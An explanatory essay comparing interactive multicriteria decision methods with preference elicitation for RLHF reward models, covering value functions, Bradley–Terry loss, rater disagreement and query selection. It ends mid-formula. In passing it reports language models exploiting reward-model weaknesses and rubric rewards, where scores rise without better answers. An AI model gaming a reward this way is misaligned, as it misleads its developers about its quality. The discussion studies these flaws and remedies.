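# What interactive multicriteria decision methods teach about eliciting human preferences for AI reward learning

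## Two ways of learning preferences by asking

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have built methods for it since the 1970s. Their typical client must choose one of many options that each trade one goal against another, such as a design that is cheaper but pollutes more, or a repair that is quicker but costs more. The client answers a question or two, a computer uses the answers to generate new options, and this repeats until the client is satisfied. Such a procedure is called an interactive method, and it belongs to the field of multicriteria decision making.

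AI researchers took up a similar approach in the 2010s. They show people two outputs of an AI system, ask which is better, and train a model on the answers to score outputs no person has looked at. They then train the system further, using the scores as the reward. This is called reward learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

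Multicriteria decision making and AI reward learning both depend on the answers people give, and researchers in the former, older field have long studied how those answers go wrong. People contradict themselves, rely too much on the first figure they see, get tired, and stop too soon. AI researchers might reasonably want to borrow these findings, but it is harder to tell whether they hold for people who compare AI outputs, since the two settings are alike mainly in that both ask people what is better.

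### Criteria, options and the decision maker

Suppose a town engineer must choose among three plans for repairing a bridge. Plan A costs 4 million euros and closes the bridge for 60 days. Plan B costs 6 million and closes it for 30 days, and plan C costs 7 million and closes it for 45. Cost and closure time are the criteria, the measured goals on which every option has a score. The engineer is the decision maker, the person whose preferences the method elicits and who is responsible for the decision.

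Plan B is both cheaper and quicker than Plan C, so C drops out before anyone asks the engineer how much money and traffic matter. Plans A and B are each better on one criterion and worse on the other, so both are Pareto optimal. For criteria that should all be low, *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) defines an option as Pareto optimal if no other available option scores at least as low on every criterion and strictly lower on at least one. B dominates C because it meets that condition against C. Dominance is the only objective information in a table of scores, as *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) points out, so anything further has to come from the decision maker.

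One way to write down what the decision maker contributes is a value function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. The simplest one for the bridge is

value = −cost − *w* × days,

with cost in millions of euros and *w* as the price of one day of closure. Plan A then scores −4 − 60*w* and plan B scores −6 − 30*w*, so A wins as long as *w* is below 1/15, or about 67,000 euros a day. An engineer who picks B thereby rules out every value function of this form with a smaller *w*. A more flexible version gives each criterion its own curve and adds up the results, so that the sixtieth day of closure can hurt more than the sixth.

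Nobody has to believe that such a formula sits in the engineer's head. Miettinen and colleagues remark that people seldom know their value function explicitly, and that it has served the field mostly as theoretical background. Some go further. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a school, multiple criteria decision aiding, whose members hold that the preferences do not exist beforehand and that the decision maker builds them while answering. The rival school assumes an ideally rational decision maker and looks for the objectively best recommendation. (In reinforcement learning the words "value function" mean something else, namely the reward a system can still expect from a given state onward, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains.)

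### One round of an interactive method

Real problems usually have more than three possible plans. Suppose the contractor can also mix A and B, so that every further 100,000 euros shortens the closure by a day and a half. There are now infinitely many Pareto optimal plans on the line between A and B. An analyst could ask for all the engineer's preferences in advance, or compute a long list of plans and let the engineer choose at the end. With an interactive method, the analyst instead asks questions throughout the search. This avoids computing plans that don't interest the engineer and leaves only a small number to look at.

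Miettinen and colleagues break the procedure into six steps. For the bridge they would go roughly like this:

1. The software works out the range of each criterion among the Pareto optimal plans: 4 to 6 million euros, 30 to 60 days.
2. It shows a neutral starting plan, say 5 million euros and 45 days.
3. The engineer states a preference. Here it takes the form of aspiration levels, the values the engineer would like to reach: 5 million euros and 40 days.
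4. The software looks for a Pareto optimal plan that fits. No plan reaches both levels, so it needs a rule for coming close. A common rule measures each shortfall as a share of that criterion's range and makes the larger share as small as possible. The result is a plan at about 5.17 million euros and 42.5 days, which misses both levels by one twelfth of their range.
5. If the software has produced several plans, the engineer picks the best so far.
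6. The engineer stops or goes back to step 3.

The rule in step 4 turns a problem with two goals into one with a single number to minimise, which a standard optimiser can solve. The engineer also learns that 40 days can't be achieved at 5 million, and can take that into account in the next request or drop the earlier wish altogether. Specialists therefore separate a learning phase, in which the person explores, from a decision phase, in which the person closes in on a choice.

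Methods differ most in the preference information they require at step 3. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) lists six kinds, shown here with answers the engineer might give.

| Kind | What the decision maker provides | An answer about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The best or worst of several options, or a ranking | "A rather than B" |
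| Trade-off | The loss on one criterion that a gain on another would make up for, starting from the current option | "80,000 euros for one day less" |
| Aspiration levels | A desired value for each criterion | "5 million and 40 days" |
| Classification | Which criteria should improve, which may stay, which may get worse | "Shorten the closure; the cost may rise" |
| Weights | The importance of each criterion | "Closure counts double" |
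| Bounds | A limit on some criteria while others improve | "As short as possible, but under 5.5 million" |

Some of these answers are easier to give than others. "Closure counts double" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what is doubled. In a weighted sum, the weights are exchange rates between criteria, and they have to hold across the whole scale, from the first day of closure to the last. Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider it demanding to ask people directly for model parameters such as these weights. They take it as a sign of the difficulty that a 1967 review already listed twenty-four ways of estimating additive value functions. Judgments about whole options, such as "A rather than B", are easier for people, who tend to be more confident in making decisions than in explaining them. Reward learning also relies mostly on such comparisons.

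### Reward learning from pairwise comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or put it into a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They gave hired contractors a description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that the two could not be compared. An answer took three to five seconds on average. For each task the contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, which took between half an hour and five hours. About an hour was enough for the backflip.

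*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same design to train a language model, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, people who compare AI outputs so that a reward model can learn from the comparisons. The raters first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each prompt in a training set of about 33,000, the raters ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

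To learn from these pairs one needs an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *d* be the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The model then sets

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

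The reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded answers are most probable. The probability of all answers together is a product; taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

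loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) ) = log(1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is now the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. If the model already puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.31. The pull on *d* at each training step equals the probability that the model had given to the rejected response. An answer the model expected therefore changes little, while one that contradicts a confident prediction pulls hard, whether the rater was right or had merely clicked the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human slips do not die out even when one option is plainly better.

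The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A score on its own therefore lacks the kind of meaning that "4 million euros" has. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by shifting the scores until the example answers written by raters averaged zero. The formula also uses the same *r* for every rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, which real groups of raters do not.

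In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that, as Lambert describes it, also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Human preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style. Many developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues show, its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so flaws in people's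 answers also affect systems trained this way.

### Where the two settings differ

The engineer will have to defend the bridge plan to the town council. Afsar and colleagues argue that a fair trial of an interactive method needs a decision maker who has expertise in the problem and feels responsible for the outcome. In their view, students can stand in only if the outcome is really theirs. A rater, by contrast, judges on behalf of others. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the person who wrote a prompt had wanted, and the raters could not see where a response would end up. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They also fixed the central trade-off in advance, asking raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater's answer is therefore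 partly a preference and partly a guess about someone else's preference or about how to follow the instructions.

There are also many raters, and they disagree. Two InstructGPT raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons went to only one rater to save money, so the data seldom show where opinions split. It is less clear how much this harms the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out raters with 69.6%. This suggests that a reward model can generalize to new raters of the same sort, but all of these raters had passed the same screening test, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers. Multicriteria methods sometimes serve groups too,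 but usually small groups of identifiable people who can talk to one another.

For the bridge, everyone knows the criteria and the scores, and the only unknown is how the engineer weighs the criteria. A paragraph of text has no table of criteria and scores. The reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 according to Liu and colleagues, and none is labeled "polite" or "accurate". Training has to determine both which features matter and how much from the same comparisons. Several tools of the older field stop working here. Without measured criteria, an analyst cannot tell whether one response dominates another, and so cannot discard a response unseen or catch a rater preferring an option that is worse in every respect. No one can state an aspiration level for an unnamed feature either. Developers could recover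 some of these abilities by defining criteria themselves. The InstructGPT raters did record whether a response invented facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model learned from the overall rankings.

An interactive session succeeds if it ends with one good plan. The value function behind it can be badly wrong about plans that cost 20 million euros without doing harm, because the engineer reviews the final plan before signing it and never considers plans that expensive. A reward model, by contrast, has to score responses that nobody has compared, and the training algorithm then searches for whatever scores highest. Liu and colleagues report that when the scores are wrong, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and its scores rise without its responses getting better. The penalty for drifting is meant to limit this. An obvious remedy is to ask the raters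 whether the trained model is any good, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns of a problem with this. If the same raters supplied the training data, their approval shows that the model fits their judgments, quirks included, but is little evidence that those judgments captured what mattered.

Reward learning comes closer to the interactive pattern when raters make new comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, which they found kept their system from exploiting errors in the learned reward. For InstructGPT, by contrast, most comparisons involved outputs of the early imitation-trained models. Even with new comparisons, raters cannot see what an answer led to and take it back in the next round, as the engineer can. They see the next pair, and their earlier answers stay in the dataset.

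The last difference is the number of answers collected. Afsar and colleagues report that decision makers in real applications go through surprisingly few rounds, and in the second part of their survey Hüllermeier and Słowiński say that fatigue limits how much data a direct dialogue can yield. By simple multiplication, the InstructGPT rankings contain at least 200,000 pairs and at most about 1.2 million. Those counts overstate the information in the rankings, because pairs from the same ranking are correlated. When the team shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Still, one careless answer has little effect among hundreds of thousands, whereas among a dozen it can send the engineer's search the wrong way. The larger total doesn't lighten the individual rater's work, since a contractor who works through a thousand pairs has answered far more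 questions than the engineer ever will.

### When a finding transfers

A direct experiment would be the best way to find out which lessons carry over, but it is hard to see how to design one. Hüllermeier and Słowiński reject an empirical contest between multicriteria methods and machine preference learning, arguing that the two have no common context of use and no objective truth to aim at. The remaining option is to ask what mechanism produced a finding. The finding transfers if that mechanism also operates in reward learning.

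An experiment might find that decision makers answer the fortieth question less carefully than the fourth. If the cause is mental fatigue, the finding also applies to raters who compare texts all day, since they tire in the same way. But the decision makers may instead have found a plan they liked by question thirty and seen no point in going on. In that case, the result would not be evidence about raters, who are not looking for a plan. The data might look identical in both cases, so whether the finding applies to raters remains an open question until someone establishes the cause.

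The same mechanism can cause different problems in the two settings. Random mistakes by tired raters largely cancel out in a big dataset, but they could ruin a session of ten questions. A bias that most raters share does not cancel out however much data the developers collect, and the training algorithm will push the language model towards whatever that bias favours.

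## How answers narrow down a value function

An engineer who picks plan B over plan A shows that avoiding a day of closure is worth at least about 67,000 euros to them. The true value could be 70,000 or 700,000 euros. Learning a value function from comparisons means collecting such limits until the remaining range is narrow enough to act on.

### What one comparison reveals

Most of the methods assume an additive value function, which values an option on each criterion separately and adds up the results:

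*U*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here *x*₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, and *u*₁ is a curve that turns this score into value. The curve may be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls as the score improves. If every curve is a straight line, the function becomes a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. We can always scale the weights to add up to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no preference.

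Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, put the popularity of the additive form down to its intuitive meaning and its relatively easy computation. The computation is easy because of what an answer does to the weights. If a decision maker prefers option *a* to option *b*, then

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ) > 0.

The analyst knows the scores, so the differences in brackets are ordinary numbers and only the weights are unknown. Each answer therefore gives a linear inequality on the weights, and standard software can handle thousands of these inequalities at once.

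A decision maker compares options scored from 0 to 10 on two criteria, where higher is better. The value of an option is the weighted sum of its scores, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. The decision maker first prefers (8, 4) to (5, 6). The value of (8, 4) is 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 4*w*, and the value of (5, 6) is 6 − *w*. So 4 + 4*w* > 6 − *w*, and *w* is above 0.4. The decision maker then prefers (6, 7) to (9, 2). This gives 7 − *w* > 2 + 7*w*, so *w* is below 0.625. The two answers have narrowed *w* from anywhere between 0 and 1 to between 0.4 and 0.625, less than a quarter of the original range.

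Some questions help more than others. Asking about (7, 6) and (4, 7) would add nothing, because the preference between them flips at *w* = 0.25, which the first answer had already ruled out. Asking about (7, 5) and (4, 8) would remove close to half of the remaining values of *w* whatever the answer, because that preference flips at 0.5. How to choose such pairs well is a research subject in itself.

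### The Zionts–Wallenius method

Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius built one of the early interactive methods on these inequalities and published it as *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (1976). In a chapter of *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977), they explain that Wallenius had tried three methods on students and managers, and that a rather naive one had done as well as or better than two state-of-the-art ones. They wanted a method that people without mathematical training could use on reasonably complex problems.

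In its basic form, the method rests on two assumptions. The criteria and the constraints are linear functions of the quantities to decide, such as tonnes of steel or hours of work. And the decision maker's value function is a weighted sum of the criteria, with weights that the decision maker can't state but does answer by. Under the first assumption the feasible plans form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Whatever the weights, at least one of the best plans lies at a corner, so the software only has to search the corners:

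1. It starts from arbitrary positive weights, for instance equal ones, and computes the corner with the highest weighted sum.
2. It looks at the neighbouring corners. Moving towards one of them means gaining on some criteria and losing on others. The software discards any trade-off that no weights still in play would make attractive.
3. The decision maker answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each of the remaining trade-offs.
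4. A "yes" becomes an inequality under which the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, and a "no" becomes the reverse. The 1977 version makes no use of "uncertain".
5. The software finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far, computes the best corner for them and goes back to step 2. It stops when there is no trade-off left to ask about.

The chapter in Bell and colleagues works through an example with three criteria and an imaginary decision maker whose true weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The search starts with equal weights, which lead to a plan scoring 24, 66 and 66. The decision maker is then offered three trade-offs. They accept one that adds 2 points on the first criterion and loses 0.5 on the second and 4.5 on the third, because the gain is worth 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 and the loss only 0.21 × 5 = 1.05. They reject the other two. Weights that fit these answers lead to a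 plan scoring 66, 30 and −12. The decision maker accepts the one remaining trade-off there, and the next plan scores 48, 60 and 12. No weights that fit all four answers give a neighbouring corner a higher overall score than this plan, so the search ends.

The final weights are 0.594, 0.160 and 0.246. The second is almost a quarter too low, but the plan is also the best one for the true weights. An interactive method can tolerate such errors because it only needs weights accurate enough to distinguish the best corner from the others.

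Answers that settle the choice among one set of options may not settle it among another. In another of the paper's examples, with two criteria, the same plan is best whenever the weight on the first criterion is between 0.25 and 0.75. But if the plan must consist of whole numbers, as it would for someone buying buses, one plan is best when that weight is below one third, another when it is between one third and two thirds, and another when it is above two thirds. The decision maker then has to answer more questions. This matters for a reward model because it has to score new sets of options throughout training.

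Zionts and Wallenius proved that their method ends at the best plan, because there are finitely many Pareto optimal corners and each round of questions, except possibly the last, eliminates at least one. The proof holds only if the method's assumptions are true and the answers are consistent. In theory, then, the arbitrary starting weights should not affect the final plan, and experimenters later tested this on real people in a study of anchoring.

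In *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method* (1983), Zionts and Wallenius extended the approach to some curved value functions, with a weaker guarantee. Miettinen explains in a doctoral dissertation on multiobjective optimization that even if the decision maker rejects all neighbouring corners, a better plan may still lie on a face between them. Miettinen also reports that the method came last of four in a 1987 experiment. People understood it easily but did not feel in control when using it.

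### Keeping every compatible value function

In each round, the Zionts–Wallenius software picks one of the many sets of weights that fit the person's answers and continues with it. Greco and colleagues object to a similar step in earlier methods that chose one value function from the many that fit a person's rankings. They argue that the choice is arbitrary and that decision makers can't easily make it themselves, because they would have to interpret the shapes of the functions' curves.

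Robust ordinal regression keeps every additive value function compatible with the answers. Option *a* is *necessarily* at least as good as *b* if all these functions give it at least as much value, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does. In the example, where *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.625, (7, 6) is necessarily better than (4, 7), while either of (7, 5) and (4, 8) is possibly better than the other.

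Infinitely many functions are compatible with the answers, but the software only has to find the one that makes *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*) as small as possible. If that difference isn't negative, the preference for *a* over *b* is necessary. For (7, 6) against (4, 7), the difference is 4*w* − 1, which has a minimum of 0.6 at *w* = 0.4, so the preference is necessary. For (7, 5) against (4, 8), it is 6*w* − 3, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.75, so the answers don't settle which option is preferred. Before the first answer, the only necessary preferences are cases of dominance. Each answer that dominance doesn't already settle adds at least one more, and the decision maker can review the growing list and object to it.

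Greco and colleagues also drop the straight lines and allow any curves that never fall. This assumption is easier to believe, but we can conclude less from the answers, because the straight lines had extended them to scores that nobody had asked about. After the same two answers, (7, 6) no longer necessarily beats (4, 7). Somebody might see no difference between a 4 and a 7 on the first criterion, care a little about getting from 7 to 8 there, and care a lot about getting from 6 to 7 on the second. That person would have given both answers and would still choose (4, 7).

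*Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) lets people say when they find two options about equally good. This answer means that the two values differ by no more than a personal threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, "about equal" for (7, 5) and (4, 8) puts *w* between 0.45 and 0.55, which cuts the remaining range by more than half. Narrowing the range this way requires knowing the person's threshold.

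Sometimes no value function fits the answers. According to Greco and colleagues, this can happen because the preferences aren't additive, are unstable, or depend on criteria missing from the table, or because the decision maker made a mistake. The software can find the smallest set of answers whose removal would restore a fit, but it can't identify the cause.

### When an answer is a slip

Suppose that the true *w* in the example is 0.35. Then (5, 6) is worth 5.65 and (8, 4) only 5.40, so the decision maker's first answer was a mistake. A method based on hard exclusion keeps only values of *w* above 0.4, which rules out the true one. Later answers can't restore it, because each new inequality can only remove values. Although the second answer was correct, it is consistent with the first, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. According to Miettinen, the Zionts–Wallenius software deletes its oldest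 inequalities when no weights satisfy them all, but here some weights do, so it would delete nothing.

With Bayesian updating, the analyst gives every value of *w* a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance that a person with that *w* would give the observed answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The analyst can calculate that chance with the Bradley–Terry model. For the first answer, the difference in value is 5*w* − 2. At the true value, *w* = 0.35, the difference is −0.25, so the chance of the slip is 1 / (1 + e^0.25), or about 0.44. The slip is therefore evidence against the true value but does not rule it out.

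| *w* | Chance of first answer | Chance of second answer | Chance of both | Under hard exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.26 | excluded |
| 0.35 (true) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.39 | excluded |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.46 | kept |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.17 | excluded |

After both answers, *w* = 0.5 fits slightly better than the true value, 0.35. If the decision maker then sees the first pair again and answers correctly, the probability of all three answers is 0.22 under *w* = 0.35 and 0.17 under *w* = 0.5, so the true value now fits better. Under hard exclusion, the same correct answer would leave no possible value of *w*.

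These figures assume that one point of value counts as one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula. If it counts as ten units, the chance of the slip falls from 0.44 to 0.08, and larger factors bring it closer to zero. Hard exclusion is the limiting case, in which the analyst assumes the decision maker never slips. So the analyst has to assume or estimate how reliable the decision maker is. Under the formula, slips also occur mainly between options of similar value. The flat 10% error rate used by Christiano and colleagues better describes someone who clicks the wrong button on an easy pair.

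Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, compared hard constraints with a Bayesian method on eight real datasets, using simulated decision makers who answered between 20 and 80 comparisons. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the inferred value functions supported the true order of each pair of options. With no wrong answers, hard constraints did better on seven of the eight datasets. With 10% wrong answers, the Bayesian method did better on all eight, but never by more than 0.004. With 30% wrong answers, its lead grew to between 0.017 and 0.057. On two datasets, the constraint method got slightly worse between 60 and 80 comparisons, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the errors in the additional answers.

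The choice therefore matters little for a careful expert who answers a few dozen questions, but it matters a great deal for reward learning, where raters give hundreds of thousands of answers and disagree so often that no single value function could satisfy every answer.

Multicriteria researchers had proposed the same remedy long before. *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* (1984) offered a logistic likelihood as an alternative to the Zionts–Wallenius method for people whose answers contradict each other or don't fit a simple value function. In *Bayesian ordinal regression for multiple criteria choice and ranking* (2022), Ru, Liu and colleagues assigned a probability to every additive value function, including those that conflict with some of the answers.

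### Options that no weighted sum selects

Allowing for mistaken answers doesn't help if the value function has the wrong form. Suppose three options score (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5) on two criteria. All three are Pareto optimal, and many people would choose (5, 5). A weighted sum with weight *w* on the first criterion and 1 − *w* on the second gives them values of 2 + 7*w*, 9 − 7*w* and 5. For every *w*, at least one of the first two values is 5.5 or more, so no weights select (5, 5).

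A decision maker who truly prefers (5, 5) to both of the others therefore gives contradictory answers, since one requires *w* to be below 0.43 and the other requires it to be above 0.57. Under hard exclusion, no value of *w* remains, and the analyst may look for a mistake that the decision maker never made. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, an extension of the Zionts–Wallenius method, attributes conflicts among its inequalities to the use of linear weights, which only approximate a curved value function. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model obscures the problem because it yields *w* = 0.5 and gives each of the two answers a probability of 38%. The answers are then treated as errors, however often the decision maker repeats them.

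An additive value function can handle this case if the value of each score follows a curve. For example, if value grows with the square root of each score, (5, 5) is worth 4.47 and the lopsided options are worth 4.41 each.

Weighted sums miss almost nothing when the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, cite a theorem by Geoffrion that, for such sets, every Pareto optimal outcome is best under some set of positive weights, possibly tied with others. This leaves aside outcomes where the gain on one criterion can be unlimited relative to the loss on another. The bridge plans between A and B all lie on a straight line, so a weighted sum picks one end of the line or, if a day is valued at exactly 67,000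 euros, rates all the plans equally. A method that considers only corners therefore can't give an engineer the 45-day compromise.

Responses to a prompt don't form a convex set, because two texts can't be averaged. But reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and a language model that alternates between responses scoring (9, 2) and (2, 9) on two criteria averages 5.5 on each. A weighted sum therefore ranks this model above one that always scores (5, 5), even though no user receives a (5.5, 5.5) response.

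Using a curve for each criterion doesn't help when the criteria interact. A reader may want more detail if an answer is correct and less if it is wrong, and no additive function can represent this, because the value it gives to detail doesn't depend on correctness. *Incremental Constraint-Based Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Functions* (Le and Haddawy, 1998) handles such cases by adding products of criteria, each with its own coefficient. If the analyst knows the curve for each criterion, an answer is still a linear inequality on the coefficients. But the number of coefficients roughly doubles with every new criterion, and ten criteria need 1,023. In one of the paper's tests with three criteria, software discarded 237 of 300 random options before the first question, because no choice of coefficients could make them the best. If the formula is wrong, this step could discard the option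 the person prefers.

### When the criteria are hidden features

The last layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum, but of the network's hidden features for a response. If those features stayed fixed, each comparison would give a linear inequality on the last layer's weights, as in the example with *w*. A model the size of GPT-3 would have 12,288 of these weights instead of one. In practice, training usually changes the features too, so the inequality for each comparison also changes during training.

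Robust ordinal regression would settle almost no new pairs here. Le and Haddawy show that, under a linear value function, earlier answers settle a new pair only when the difference between the two new options is a sum of earlier differences between preferred and rejected options, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. With fewer comparisons than features, two new responses will nearly always differ in some way that no earlier pair did, so weights that fit the earlier answers can rank either one first. Dominance can't settle the pair either, because the features are unnamed. InstructGPT's raters supplied more pairs than GPT-3 has features, but a network that can also reshape its features can fit the same answers in many different ways. Standard training keeps only the best fit, a practice that Greco and colleagues criticise.

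The probabilistic interpretation of an answer still applies. The network also avoids the problem with (5, 5), since it can give its highest score to any response and make the value of detail depend on correctness. Raters can still judge whole responses without naming the features, much as people in Le and Haddawy's example can choose between two films without knowing the costume designers.

### Reward models with separately scored criteria

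Some recent reward models return to scoring each criterion separately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) contrasts the usual single score with separate scores for attributes of a response, such as correctness or verbosity, which make a model easier to interpret and steer. One dataset for this purpose, HelpSteer, covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) uses all five as separate targets for a reward model because such preferences may conflict.

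In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every prompt comes with its own checklist. A language model judges whether a response meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. This reward is an additive value function, with all the weaknesses of one. If a rubric for a medical emergency gives weight 5 to telling the user to call an ambulance and weight 1 to each of five points of clarity and tone, a response that meets all five but never mentions the ambulance scores 0.5, the same as one that says only "call an ambulance". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) classes it as reward hacking when a language model learns to make up for a missed critical item with easier ones. It proposes instead to group items so that a group counts only if the response meets every item in it.

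*MINT* (2026) has a judge score two qualities independently and uses the lower score as the reward. Under this rule, (5, 5) beats both (9, 2) and (2, 9), but it also ties with (5, 9), which dominates it. Multicriteria researchers found the same flaw in their rule of minimising the largest shortfall, and Miettinen describes a fix that would work here too, which is to choose the tied option with the smallest total shortfall. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) feeds the same item scores into a plain sum, a gating rule and a probabilistic model, so that such rules can be compared fairly.

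Developers seldom set the weights by questioning people. They tune them by hand, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which cites the weight on response length in Moonshot's language model Kimi k1.5. *SAW* (2026) describes fixed weights as standard and proposes adjusting them during training. *Focal Reward* (2026) lists methods that adapt weights to the context or to preferences attached to a prompt, but finds that they mostly apply to broad objectives and seldom to individual rubric items.

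The inequalities of the 1970s would apply here with little change. Suppose two responses score 0.9 and 0.7 on correctness, 0.4 and 0.9 on formatting, and the same on safety. A rater who prefers the first must weight correctness more than 2.5 times as heavily as formatting. A few dozen such answers could show whether the developers' weights, or any weights, match what raters want. However, the scores would be a judge's estimates, whereas the engineer had a contractor's figures, and raters may respond to qualities that the list leaves out. The method would also work better for a fixed list like HelpSteer's than for rubrics written anew for each prompt, because a weight learned on one checklist gives no information about the items on the next.

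## Choosing the next comparison

Ten options form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million. Nobody will compare them all, and many of the comparisons would be unnecessary because earlier answers often settle them. A query is informative if the analyst can expect its answer, whichever way it goes, to reduce the uncertainty that matters for how the answers will be used.

### Finding the best option, ranking them all, or estimating the value function

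Suppose that the two answers in the earlier example have narrowed *w* to between 0.4 and 0.625, and that the decision maker has three options, scoring (8, 7), (7, 5) and (4, 8). The first is worth 7 + *w*, which is at least 7.4, while the second is worth at most 6.25 and the third at most 6.4. If the decision maker only wants the best option, they can take (8, 7) without another question. A full ranking requires one more comparison, between (7, 5) and (4, 8), because their order changes at *w* = 0.5. The answer completes the ranking but only narrows *w* to between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.625, so an analyst who wants to apply the value function to options that don't exist yet has reason to keep asking.

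Reward learning resembles this last case, since a reward model has to score responses that no one has written yet. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) set a slightly different target, predicting the preferred response in every pair of a dataset. They object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best response, because a model that picks the best of three can still rank the other two in the wrong order.

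In a related problem called dueling bandits, each comparison also earns a reward that depends on how good the two options are. A website that tests two search rankings on real visitors, for example, has reason to show good rankings as well as informative ones. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, point out that comparisons in preference elicitation earn no such reward. The analyst can therefore ask about two poor options if the answer helps, but can usually ask only a few questions.

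### Cutting the set of compatible value functions

The simplest selection rule looks for a pair that divides the compatible value functions evenly. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the share of these functions that give option *a* more value than option *b*. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

min( *s*(*a*, *b*), *s*(*b*, *a*) ).

If every *w* between 0.4 and 0.625 is equally likely, 56% of the functions rank (7, 5) above (4, 8) and 44% rank it below, so this pair scores 0.44 out of a possible 0.5. A pair scores 0 if earlier answers have already settled it. If every answer halved the range of *w*, ten answers would shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width. When there are several weights, software estimates the shares by drawing thousands of compatible functions at random.

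An even split suits an analyst who wants to know *w*. It is less suitable for finding the best option, because the most evenly split pair here consists of two options that cannot win. For that purpose, the analyst can count the options that are best under at least one compatible function and ask the question that should shorten this list most. The count is coarse, though. Three candidates might come first under 50%, 25% and 25% of the functions, or under 98%, 1% and 1%. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, distinguishes the two cases:

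*H* = −( *p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … ).

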